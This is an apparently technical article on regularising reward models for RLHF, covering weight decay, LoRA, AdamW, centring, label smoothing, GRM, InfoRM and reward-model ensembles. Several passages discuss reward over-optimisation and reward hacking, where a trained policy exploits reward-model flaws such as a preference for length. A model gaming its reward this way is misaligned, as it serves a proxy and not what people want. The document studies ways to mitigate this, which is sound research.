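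### One comparison, two penalties

Take a single comparison with gap t, and add a squared penalty:

J(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)) + (λ/2)t².

The loss is lowest where the gradients of the data term and the penalty cancel, which happens when 1/(1 + e^t) = λt. At λ = 0.1, the gap t is about 1.63 and the preference probability is 0.84. The earlier example, with ten unanimous comparisons and λ = 1, gave the same gap because only the ratio of λ to the number of comparisons matters.

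If the network instead computes the gap as a product of two weights, t = ab, with the same decay on each, the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). For a given t, this is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it then equals λ|t|. The total loss is now smallest where 1/(1 + e^t) = λ. With λ = 0.1, this gives t = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and a probability of 0.90. The reward model is more confident than before, even though λ and the gaps the network can represent are unchanged.

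| λ | Gap, decay on t | Probability | Gap, decay on a and b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | 4.60 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 66% | 0 | 50% |

The last row shows that the two penalties behave differently at zero. A single comparison pulls the gap away from zero with a force of at most 0.5. The squared penalty exerts no force at zero, so the gap always moves at least a little, but the penalty λ|t| exerts its full force there and cancels that pull at λ = 0.5. Redundant weights therefore make the penalty stronger on weak evidence and weaker on large gaps. With three weights multiplied together and λ = 0.1, the gap rises to about 2.5.

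In Bayesian terms, decay on t gives the most probable gap under a normal prior, while decay on a and b gives the gap that would be most probable under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. Drawing a and b from normal distributions and multiplying them gives a different distribution, with an even sharper peak. This mismatch arises because the most probable setting depends on how one writes the parameters. A value of λ therefore has no fixed meaning as a prior on scores until one specifies the architecture.

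A squared penalty on scores is useful in practice when the scores themselves are the parameters. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a training method for software-engineering agents that fits a score to each attempt at a task from pairwise comparisons, with a squared penalty on the scores. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score. But in an ordinary reward model, weight decay acts on weights that all responses share, and a developer who wants to restrain the scores has to penalise them separately.

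### Smaller errors, same ranking

In the three-response example, a squared penalty with λ = 0.1 on the gap between A and C reduces C's false lead from infinity to 1.63. Best-of-N still selects C, because a penalty centred on zero can shrink a wrong preference but can't reverse it.

A KL-penalised policy benefits a little more from the penalty on the reward model, because it depends on the size of the reward gaps. Its optimal probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β). With β = 1, equal starting probabilities and a correctly learned gap of 1 between A and B, the policy chooses C 79 per cent of the time and A 15 per cent. Without the penalty on the reward model, it would choose C every time. But the starting policy chose A, the only good response, a third of the time, so the penalty on the reward model limits the harm from optimisation but still leaves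 the policy worse than it started.

If weight decay shrinks every score by the same factor, it does not change any rankings. For a KL-penalised policy, halving every score is the same as doubling the KL coefficient β, which a developer could do without retraining the reward model. Weight decay can make a reward model better to optimise against only if it shrinks the mistaken score differences more than the correct ones.

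### LoRA and the nuclear norm

LoRA has the same structure as the two-weight example, because it adds the learned product BA to a frozen pretrained matrix W₀. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, explain what decay on both factors does under stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. Minimising

loss + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

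is equivalent to minimising

loss + λ‖BA‖∗, with the rank of BA no higher than the LoRA rank.

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and ‖BA‖∗ is the nuclear norm of BA, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along one of its independent directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

A change with one singular value of 4 and a change with four singular values of 2 both have a squared size of 16, so an ordinary squared penalty on the change is the same for both. Their nuclear norms are 4 and 8, so decay on the factors favours changes concentrated in a few directions. It also removes weak directions altogether, just as λ|t| removed the weak evidence in the table.

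When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the rank of the best change fell from 749 with no penalty to 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.1. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the rank was already 1 at λ = 0.005, so a value that suits one task may be far too strong for another. Kim and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the curvature of the loss, that LoRA training near the best solution settles either there or at a poor solution with full rank and large weights. They argue that the poor solution is unlikely in practice, because LoRA starts with no change and weight decay keeps the change small.

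However, low rank does not guarantee a cleaner reward. A reward model limited to a rank-one change could still confuse correctness with length, because that change can respond to a single direction that mixes the two.

It is also not settled whether the nuclear norm is a better penalty than the squared size. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) reports that image classifiers built from factorised layers did better with a squared penalty on the product than with decay on the factors. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) reports that directly shrinking singular values made image and text classifiers more robust to wrong labels than a matched squared penalty did. These results are compatible because the factorised layers already had a low rank, so pushing them further towards low rank could help less, while the newer experiments applied the penalty to whole weight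 matrices. The newer result is more relevant here because wrong labels are common in preference data, but it concerns classification, not reward modelling.

Developers might also gain from turning off weight decay partway through training. In experiments on GPT-2 with LoRA, *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) found that stronger decay lowered the nuclear norm of the weight change relative to its overall size. After decay was turned off at step 200 of 500, the model could train without it for a period while that ratio was still fairly low. In a similar test on an image model, the same schedule improved validation accuracy by more than one percentage point over constant decay at a similar ratio.

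Weight decay also takes time to become equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty, because the equivalence requires the two factors to be balanced and LoRA starts with one random and the other zero. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially, at a rate that depends on the learning rate multiplied by λ. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, gradient descent removes about 0.6 per cent of the imbalance in 300 steps. A short run on preference data could therefore end long before decay starts to act as a nuclear-norm penalty.

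### Why AdamW's decay is not a normal prior

For plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights and adding a squared penalty are the same thing. With gradient g and learning rate η, both give

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

Most developers of language models use Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so that all parameters move at roughly similar speeds. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 10 and the other has typical gradients of 0.1, the penalty shrinks the first a hundred times more slowly than the second. AdamW avoids this by using decoupled weight decay, which applies the shrinkage separately, after the division, so both weights shrink by the same proportion.

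AdamW's decoupled weight decay is not equivalent to a squared penalty. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges under standard conditions on its settings, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Adam's normalised steps have a size of about η, and decay pulls a weight back by ηλ|θ|, so the two balance when |θ| = 1/λ. Inside those limits there is no penalty, so the corresponding prior is uniform over a box and, unlike the normal prior, does not favour smaller weights.

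In the one-comparison example, the loss always pushes t upwards, so AdamW with λ = 0.1 takes t to its limit of 10, where the preference probability is 99.995 per cent. With the squared penalty and the same λ, the probability stopped at 84 per cent.

*LoRA-Muon* (2026) points out that applying decoupled weight decay to each LoRA factor multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, so the learned change decays about twice as fast as a full matrix would with the same setting. It proposes multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ) instead. Without such a correction, copying λ from a full fine-tuning recipe into a LoRA recipe roughly doubles the effective decay.

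### Decay before a normalisation layer

A normalisation layer divides its input by the input's size. If a weight matrix W feeds directly into one, replacing W with 2W doesn't change the output, since the layer divides out the extra factor of 2. Weight decay on W therefore doesn't make the function simpler.

Weight decay changes the speed of learning here, so it works mostly as an adjustment to the learning-rate schedule. When W is half as large, a step of the same size turns it through about twice the angle. The effective learning rate therefore doubles with Adam, which fixes the size of the step, and quadruples with plain gradient descent, where the gradient is also twice as large.

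This holds exactly only when nothing else enters the normalisation. In a typical transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next normalisation acts on that total. Shrinking one layer's weights therefore reduces that layer's contribution relative to the others, which changes the function.

The scalar head of a reward model usually comes after the last normalisation layer, so decay on the head shrinks the scores. But even a small head can produce large scores. If the normalised state has 8,192 entries with a typical size of 1, its length is about 90, and a head of length 0.1 can give scores from −9 to 9. Shrinking the head scales all the scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

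### Towards zero or towards the pretrained weights

Decay towards zero makes sense for a network that starts from random weights. A reward model starts from a language model whose weights already encode grammar, facts and some ability to judge an argument. If the preference data say nothing about a particular weight, decay towards zero gradually erases what pretraining put there. The alternative penalty is

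(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the pretrained setting. This leaves such a weight where it was. As a prior, it is a normal distribution centred on the pretrained network, which is a much more reasonable belief than one centred on a network that computes nothing.

In LoRA, weight decay pulls the model towards its pretrained weights, because W₀ is frozen and only the change BA shrinks. The same setting therefore preserves pretrained knowledge in LoRA but erodes it in full fine-tuning. *GPart* (2026) notes that decay on LoRA's factors controls only an upper bound on the size of the change. Its proposed fine-tuning method maps a short trainable vector onto the full set of weights without altering distances, so decay on that vector is exactly a squared penalty on w − w₀. Under any of these methods, the scalar head is an exception because it has no pretrained value, so it is natural to decay it towards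 zero.

A reward model can stay close to the pretrained network and still rely on a false cue such as length. If the language model already represents length clearly, a tiny change to the weights is enough to make the score depend on it.

### Other limits on the weights

Developers can restrict the weights without any decay, by capping the LoRA rank, freezing layers, penalising the number of active weights or stopping early. The last two, like decay, also affect which cue a reward model relies on. Return to the training pairs in which the correct answer is always the longer one and the score gap is 2, and suppose the network represents length three times as strongly as correctness. With weights u on length and v on correctness, 3u + v = 2. Each limit selects a different solution:

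| Limit | Weights on length and correctness | Share of the gap due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, or stopping gradient descent early | 0.6 and 0.2 | 90% |
| Sparsity penalty (sum of absolute weights) | 0.67 and 0 | 100% |
| Equal bounds on each weight, as with AdamW at convergence | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75% |

The sparsity penalty gives the simplest reward model, but that model is also the worst because it ignores correctness entirely. The same penalty would give the best model if the network represented correctness more strongly than length.

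A cap on LoRA rank greatly reduces the parameter count but still leaves more than enough parameters to fit wrong labels. At rank 16, the change to a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 262,000 parameters instead of 67 million. Adapting one such matrix in each of 80 layers gives 21 million parameters, or around 500 for each comparison in a dataset of 40,000.

Freezing everything except the scalar head is a much stricter constraint. A head with 8,192 weights can usually fit random labels on up to about 16,000 comparisons, twice the number of weights, but almost never on many more. With 40,000 noisy comparisons, the data would therefore very probably not be separable, and the Bradley-Terry loss would have a finite minimum even without a penalty. However, the reward model could then use only what the language model already represents in its final layer.

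Early stopping limits the gap much as a penalty does. In the one-comparison example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 1.63, the gap under the squared penalty, after about 57 steps, and 2.20, the gap under the two-weight version, after about 102. Stopping at step 57 therefore has about the same effect as setting λ = 0.1 for that comparison. The match is looser over a whole dataset, because training fits common and prominent patterns first and the quirks of individual pairs later.

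Training for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, also helps protect the model. Each comparison is new to the network, so the loss just before the update is a fair test of prediction. From the second pass onwards, the network can also lower the loss by recognising pairs whose labels it has already seen. Zhu and colleagues propose a method for training longer that moves the labels towards the model's own predictions after each epoch. A label with little support elsewhere in the data then loses influence before the reward gap can grow very large. They report better reward models both in simulated problems with three responses and in neural networks.

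### What published recipes suggest

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 reward models, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with AdamW for one epoch, in batches of 128 comparisons, and tried constant learning rates of one, two and three millionths. They evaluated checkpoints saved at regular intervals and reported the best step, which ranged from 50 to 433 depending on the dataset. They list the optimiser, learning rates and number of steps, but no value for weight decay.

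The omission probably made little difference. Their best English-language model was trained for 200 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so even λ = 0.1 would have shrunk each weight by 0.004 per cent. A weight of 0.02 would have shrunk by less than 0.000001, while Adam's updates could have moved it about 500 times as far, by up to about 0.0004. Shrinking the weights by 1 per cent would have required λ = 25. Among their best runs, the one with the largest product of learning rate and steps would have shrunk its weights by only about 0.01 per cent at λ = 0.1. Xie and Li's theorem about where AdamW converges also has little bearing on such a run, because decay at these settings needs millions of steps to take full effect.

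The small learning rate and small number of steps restrain a reward model trained this way by keeping every weight close to its pretrained value, so the starting point matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's previous dataset, reports a RewardBench score of 93.7 for a model trained first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. Reversing the order gave 92.2.

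No published experiment appears to vary weight decay alone in training a reward model, though one may exist in an appendix. The evidence that decay lowers rank or improves robustness to bad labels comes from classifiers and general language models, often trained for much longer than reward models. At NVIDIA's learning rates, comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.1 would almost certainly show no difference. An informative test would need far larger values of λ, many more steps, or decay on the scalar head alone with its own learning rate.

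## What do penalties on scores and internal features do?

A penalty on the scores has the same value for all weights that produce the same scores. Splitting one weight into two factors or moving scale between layers therefore does not reduce it, though such redundancies made the effect of weight decay depend on the architecture. Developers can also penalise internal features, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to a score. With either kind of penalty, developers have to choose what to penalise, and some choices make a reward model's mistakes smaller without correcting any of them.

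### Centring

Centring fixes the free constant in each prompt's scores by adding this term to the loss on each pair:

λ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The medical answers that scored 6.2 and 5.4 in the earlier example sum to 11.6, so the squared term is about 135. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 have the same gap but no penalty. The penalty's gradient is identical for both scores, so it pushes them equally in the same direction and does not reduce overconfidence. Even scores of 100 and −100 have no penalty, because they sum to zero.

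This changes if a response appears in several pairs. When annotators compare every pair among n answers to one prompt, the squared terms add up to

(n − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)².

With three or more answers, this is zero only if every score is zero, so centring then shrinks the gaps as well.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a recipe for multimodal reward models, tried centring weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default configuration. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, a common attempt to counter length bias, brought no improvement either. The effect of this division depends on the free constant in the scores. It ranks the longer of two answers lower if both score 3, but higher if both score −3.

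### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose centring a whole batch of comparisons at once. For a batch B containing |B| pairs, they add λ times

L_BSR = [ (1 / 2|B|) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) ]²,

which is the square of the batch's average score.

Their argument starts from the last layer, where the score is

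r = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos ψ.

Here h is the hidden state that enters the scalar head, w is the head's weight vector and ψ is the angle between them. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the length of w started near 1 and stayed there, so the network had to widen its reward gaps through the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew steadily during training, and so did the spread of that distance. They conclude that excessive dispersion in the lengths of hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation. By over-optimisation they mean that accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar models. This is closer to overfitting than to the decline in quality that follows from optimising a policy.

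The experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human annotators. Llama and Qwen reward models were trained on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, then tested on new prompts and on responses from four other language models. The batch penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in every combination. A loss that pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately, which should increase dispersion, did worse than plain Bradley-Terry. A loss that divides each score gap by √(r₊² + r₋²) removes the scores' magnitude and caps the predicted probability at 80 per cent, but it also underperformed in every combination, so large scores can't be the whole problem.

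The formula also fits the explanation poorly. Its derivative with respect to each score is the batch average divided by |B|, which is the same for every response. A batch with scores of 10, −10, 8 and −8 therefore has no penalty at all. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which would follow from penalising the average squared score instead. If m is the midpoint of a pair's two scores, the printed penalty averages

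(mean of m)² + (variance of m) / |B|

over random batches, and the gap within a pair appears in neither term. Unless the experiments used a different penalty from the printed one, any effect on extreme scores must be indirect.

The penalty still changed the reward model's behaviour. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RM-Bench. A pair of answers in that benchmark is hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and easy if the right answer does.

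| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy didn't change. The model gained about as much on hard pairs as it lost on easy ones, as one would expect if it relied less on style. Another team trained the checkpoint in the top row, but accuracy on hard pairs also rises across the three runs that Hong and colleagues did themselves, so the penalty is probably responsible.

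Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the model with λ = 0.001. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its responses averaged 1,337 characters, compared with 2,180 for a policy trained against the unpenalised model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 9.02 per cent, up from 8.41, which they describe as a 7 per cent gain. This result is less convincing than the drop in length, because the difference is only 0.61 of a percentage point and sampling error alone is around one point on the benchmark's 805 prompts.

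*When Distance Distracts* (2025) tested the same penalty on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model averaged 72.2 on RewardBench but scored only 40.4 on the hard chat questions, less than random guessing would. The paper focuses on a different problem in the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient for the scalar head has size

σ(−gap) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

so a pair whose hidden states are 40 apart moves the head ten times as much as an equally misjudged pair whose hidden states are 4 apart. Pairs with subtle differences therefore contribute little to training. The proposed remedy reweights the pairs to offset this, whereas the batch penalty treats every pair alike.

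### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits confidence directly by replacing the target probability of 1 with 1 − ε. The loss on a pair with gap t becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(t) − ε log σ(−t) = −log σ(t) + εt,

which is lowest when σ(t) = 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, the gap stops at ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and the predicted probability at 90 per cent. Weight decay on two factors gave exactly these values at λ = 0.1, because for positive gaps it amounts to the same linear penalty. Label smoothing gives them whatever the architecture.

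Unlike a prior, label smoothing does not lose influence as evidence accumulates. After a thousand unanimous comparisons of the same two responses, the target is still 90 per cent. If annotators split 70 to 30, the average target is 66 per cent, and more data will not bring it to 70. Smoothing also cannot overturn a wrong label. In the earlier example, where C won its only comparison with A by chance, smoothing leaves C ahead by 2.20.

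Experimental results on label smoothing conflict. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. With 40,000 comparisons, it lowered the RewardBench average of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 72.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that smoothing raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 61.1 to 65.8 on the smaller of its two training sets. Because the two teams got opposite results from the same base model, differences of a few points in this literature deserve little weight.

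### Iterative data smoothing

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose for training over several epochs, gives each pair its own target. The target y starts at 1 for the annotators' choice, and after each epoch it becomes

y ← (1 − β) y + β σ(t),

where t is the model's current gap and β controls how fast the labels move. If the model's prediction stays at 50 per cent and β = 0.1, the target falls to 67 per cent after ten epochs.

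This can correct the ranking in the three-response example. Suppose all the scores start at zero. The thousand comparisons between A and B move A to about 0.5 and B to about −0.5. The single comparison with C has too little weight to move C far from zero, so the model predicts that A beats C 62 per cent of the time. The wrong label moves towards that prediction, and A stays ranked first. This works only if the labels change faster than C's score.

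The method discounts rare comparisons whether they are right or wrong. If the correct answer is also the longer one in most training pairs, the few pairs where it is shorter are the only evidence against a preference for length. A model that has already learned to favour length would predict the opposite of those labels and gradually rewrite them.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

Developers can also penalise score differences that they believe should not exist. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty when a response and a paraphrase of it get different scores. The resulting reward model was more robust than one trained in the standard way, even to changes very different from paraphrasing, and it led to better outputs when used for alignment. The benefit did not extend to safety questions, presumably because the training data did not include any. The penalty adds information that the labels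 lack, which is that wording alone should not matter. A developer would need another such assumption to address length, because a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original.

### Keeping the language model's features

The scalar head starts with random weights, and training through it can distort the features that the network learned in pretraining. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which Yang and colleagues propose, protects those features by keeping the original next-word head alongside the scalar head. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimises

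(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text, where L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x)).

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the next-word head assigns to the preferred response. Because log π(y⁺ | x) is negative, the slope of L_text with respect to it always has a magnitude between β/2 and β. The extra term is therefore close to ordinary language-model training on the preferred responses.

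GRM does not single out any feature for removal. It makes the network pay for losing features that help it write text, and leaves it free to change the rest. Freezing the network would protect everything, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments this reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.1 to 63.8 per cent. GRM did better than either extreme, especially on data from other sources:

| Training pairs | Test data | Plain Bradley-Terry | GRM |
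|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Same source | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Same source | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 73.0% |

Yang and colleagues motivate the extra loss with an adversarial argument. They penalise the reward model by the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could obtain from it, then use the known formula for the optimal policy to turn this penalty into text-generation losses. In practice, they replace that policy with a separate next-word head, which no longer has to match the reward. The argument therefore doesn't prove that GRM resists an adversarial policy.

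Yang and colleagues also tested GRM under optimisation, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on their whole preference dataset in place of human judgement. When they selected the best of up to 405 responses, a 7-billion-parameter GRM reached an average true score of about 1.5, against 0.5 for the plain model. GRM also still performed well when they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Random flips are an easier problem than a shared preference for length, because they don't consistently favour any feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may differ from real noise.

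The later tests in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* suggest that GRM's benefit depends on the amount of data and the base model. With Gemma 2, GRM raised the RewardBench average from 67.5 to 78.8 on the smaller training set but slightly lowered it, from 76.4 to 75.8, on the larger one. With the older Gemma model, GRM raised the average from 67.3 to 69.8 even on the larger set.

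### The information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to remove information from the features. Their network turns each response into a random vector S, and the head computes the score from S. If X is the text and Y is the annotators' choice, the goal is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

The mutual information I(S; Y) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about the choice. The other term measures what S retains about the text beyond what the choice itself reveals. Computing these quantities directly is impractical, so training minimises a bound instead:

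−log σ(g(S⁺) − g(S⁻)) + β [KL(p(S⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(S⁻) ‖ N(0, I))],

where g is the head and N(0, I) is standard normal noise. For each entry of S, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance v, and the KL cost is

½ (μ² + v − 1 − ln v).

The penalty is zero for an entry with mean 0 and variance 1, which is pure noise. An entry with mean 2 and variance 0.25 gives the head information about the response, and its penalty is 2.32 nats. Shrinking the entry and enlarging the head's weights to compensate doesn't avoid the penalty. Dividing the entry by ten gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0025, which raises the penalty to 2.52 nats. Training therefore turns entries that don't help to predict the labels into noise.

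The bottleneck filters out information that doesn't predict the labels well enough to offset the penalty for encoding it. Miao and colleagues describe this less exactly, as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length predicts the labels, so the bottleneck may keep it. The method should be better at removing quirks of individual pairs than at removing a false cue that runs through the whole dataset. If the correct answer is always the longer one, S needs to encode only correctness or length, and the penalty favours whichever takes less information to encode.

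Miao and colleagues ran simulations in which they trained policies against reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and treated the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. With the standard reward model, the true score eventually fell while the model's own score rose. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even after the team flipped 25 per cent of the labels. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the policies' responses. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the InfoRM policy won 54.5 per cent of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0 per cent. Against a standard policy with a KL penalty, a fairer comparison, it won 49.0 per cent and lost 19.5 per cent. Miao and colleagues note that these win rates depend on the wording of GPT-4's instructions.

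The bottleneck may also help warn of over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues cluster the trained policy's responses by their S vectors, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, and add up these distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. Most of the responses that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised had S vectors far from those of the starting policy's responses. The index measures how unusual responses are, so a new and better way of answering might also raise it. The successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps the same training objective and uses it to detect and mitigate reward hacking.

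### Richer features and cyclic preferences

GRM preserves features, while InfoRM discards them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer set of features is not always better, because it can expose disagreements that no single score can represent.

Suppose three annotators rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is consistent, but in their pooled rankings A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A score gap of ln 2 would match each two-thirds majority, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. Score differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no set of scores fits all three majorities. A reward model minimises its loss by scoring the answers equally, and that loss is still 0.057 nats per comparison higher than if it predicted the two-thirds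 majorities exactly.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people would treat differently. The agreement cost comes from distinctions that the features do capture but that no set of scores can fit. Their lower bound has a term for each part:

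excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ² / 2) P.

Here e is the mean squared error that merging responses causes in the preference probabilities, P is a weighted frequency of cycles among triples of responses, and ℓ is the smallest gap in log-odds that counts towards a cycle. Adding features never increases e, but it can reveal more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

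The decomposition is sound, but it gives less reason to restrict features than this suggests. In the example of the cycle, features that cannot distinguish A from C eliminate the agreement cost, because each merged pair now looks like an even split. The embedding loss is then 0.057 nats, so the total has not changed. More generally, if a richer representation contains everything in a simpler one, the head can ignore the additions and produce the same scores as before. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise. If the measured total rises, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in incomplete fitting or in having too few comparisons for each group of responses. (The lower bound applies only to rewards whose gaps stay within a limit, and that limit changes with the features.)

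Dong and colleagues also prove that if training alternates between fitting the reward and shifting the responses towards higher scores, it settles only when the reward is constant on the remaining responses. This result applies to repeated rounds of training without a KL penalty, not to a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset. To represent cyclic preferences, developers would need a preference model that reads both responses together.

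### Which penalties change the ranking?

Centring is the only one of these penalties designed to leave rankings unchanged, and it does so by shifting scores, not rescaling them. None of the penalties multiplies every score by exactly the same factor, a change that adjusting the KL coefficient during policy training could undo.

Label smoothing shrinks the score gap between two responses that annotators compared only with each other, but keeps their order. It shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, however, which can reverse the order of responses that annotators never compared directly. Suppose A beats B 99 per cent of the time, C beats D 90 per cent of the time, and D beats B 90 per cent of the time. Without smoothing, the fitted scores put A 4.60 above B and C 4.39 above B, so A ranks first. With ε = 0.1, these leads shrink to 2.11 and 3.03, and C ranks first.

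Iterative data smoothing can reverse even a direct comparison if the rest of the data favours the opposite ranking. The batch penalty reordered many pairs on RM-Bench, although its formula looks like a shift in scores. This helped where style was misleading and hurt where it was informative. The paraphrase penalty, GRM and InfoRM all change what the score depends on, so they can change rankings too. Of these, only the paraphrase penalty adds a judgement from outside the labels about what should not affect the score. GRM and InfoRM can still learn to prefer longer answers if the annotators did.

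## How much do ensembles of reward models help?

With each penalty so far, the developer ends up with one reward model out of the many that fit the comparisons, while an ensemble keeps several. Developers usually train the same network on the same comparisons a few times with different random seeds, which change the scalar head's starting weights and the order of the data. The members should agree where the comparisons determine the score, but may differ by chance elsewhere. A spread between their scores is therefore a sign that the comparisons may not determine the score, which developers can't get from a single model.

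Separate training runs do produce different reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models with identical data and settings, which gave widely varying scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, since each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing their ranking. Rankings are therefore a cleaner test. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models with nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, and two models built on different pretraining runs still chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time.

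### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning the scores r₁, …, r_J of J members into one:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median of the members' scores, and the mean minus the standard deviation. For example, five members might score response A at 5.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and response B at 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4.

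| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.51 | 1.50 |

Only the mean selects A, because one member's 5.0 is enough to lift the average. The minimum guards against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But it can also reject a good response because a single member underrates it.

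Under the variance rule, doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be retuned whenever the scores grow, which they tend to do throughout training. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this.

The free constant for each prompt also causes problems for ensembles. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score, so the ensemble acts as a single model for that prompt. The mean only shifts by a constant, which doesn't change how the answers rank. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their members with the centring penalty before taking a minimum or a median.

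### Why subtract uncertainty?

The ensemble's mean score is a sensible estimate for a single response judged on its own, and subtracting anything from it would only introduce a bias. Subtracting can make sense when choosing among many responses, because some will score highly by chance. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Anyone who searches enough places will find a chance fluctuation that looks like a discovery, so physicists demand a larger deviation when they have searched more places.

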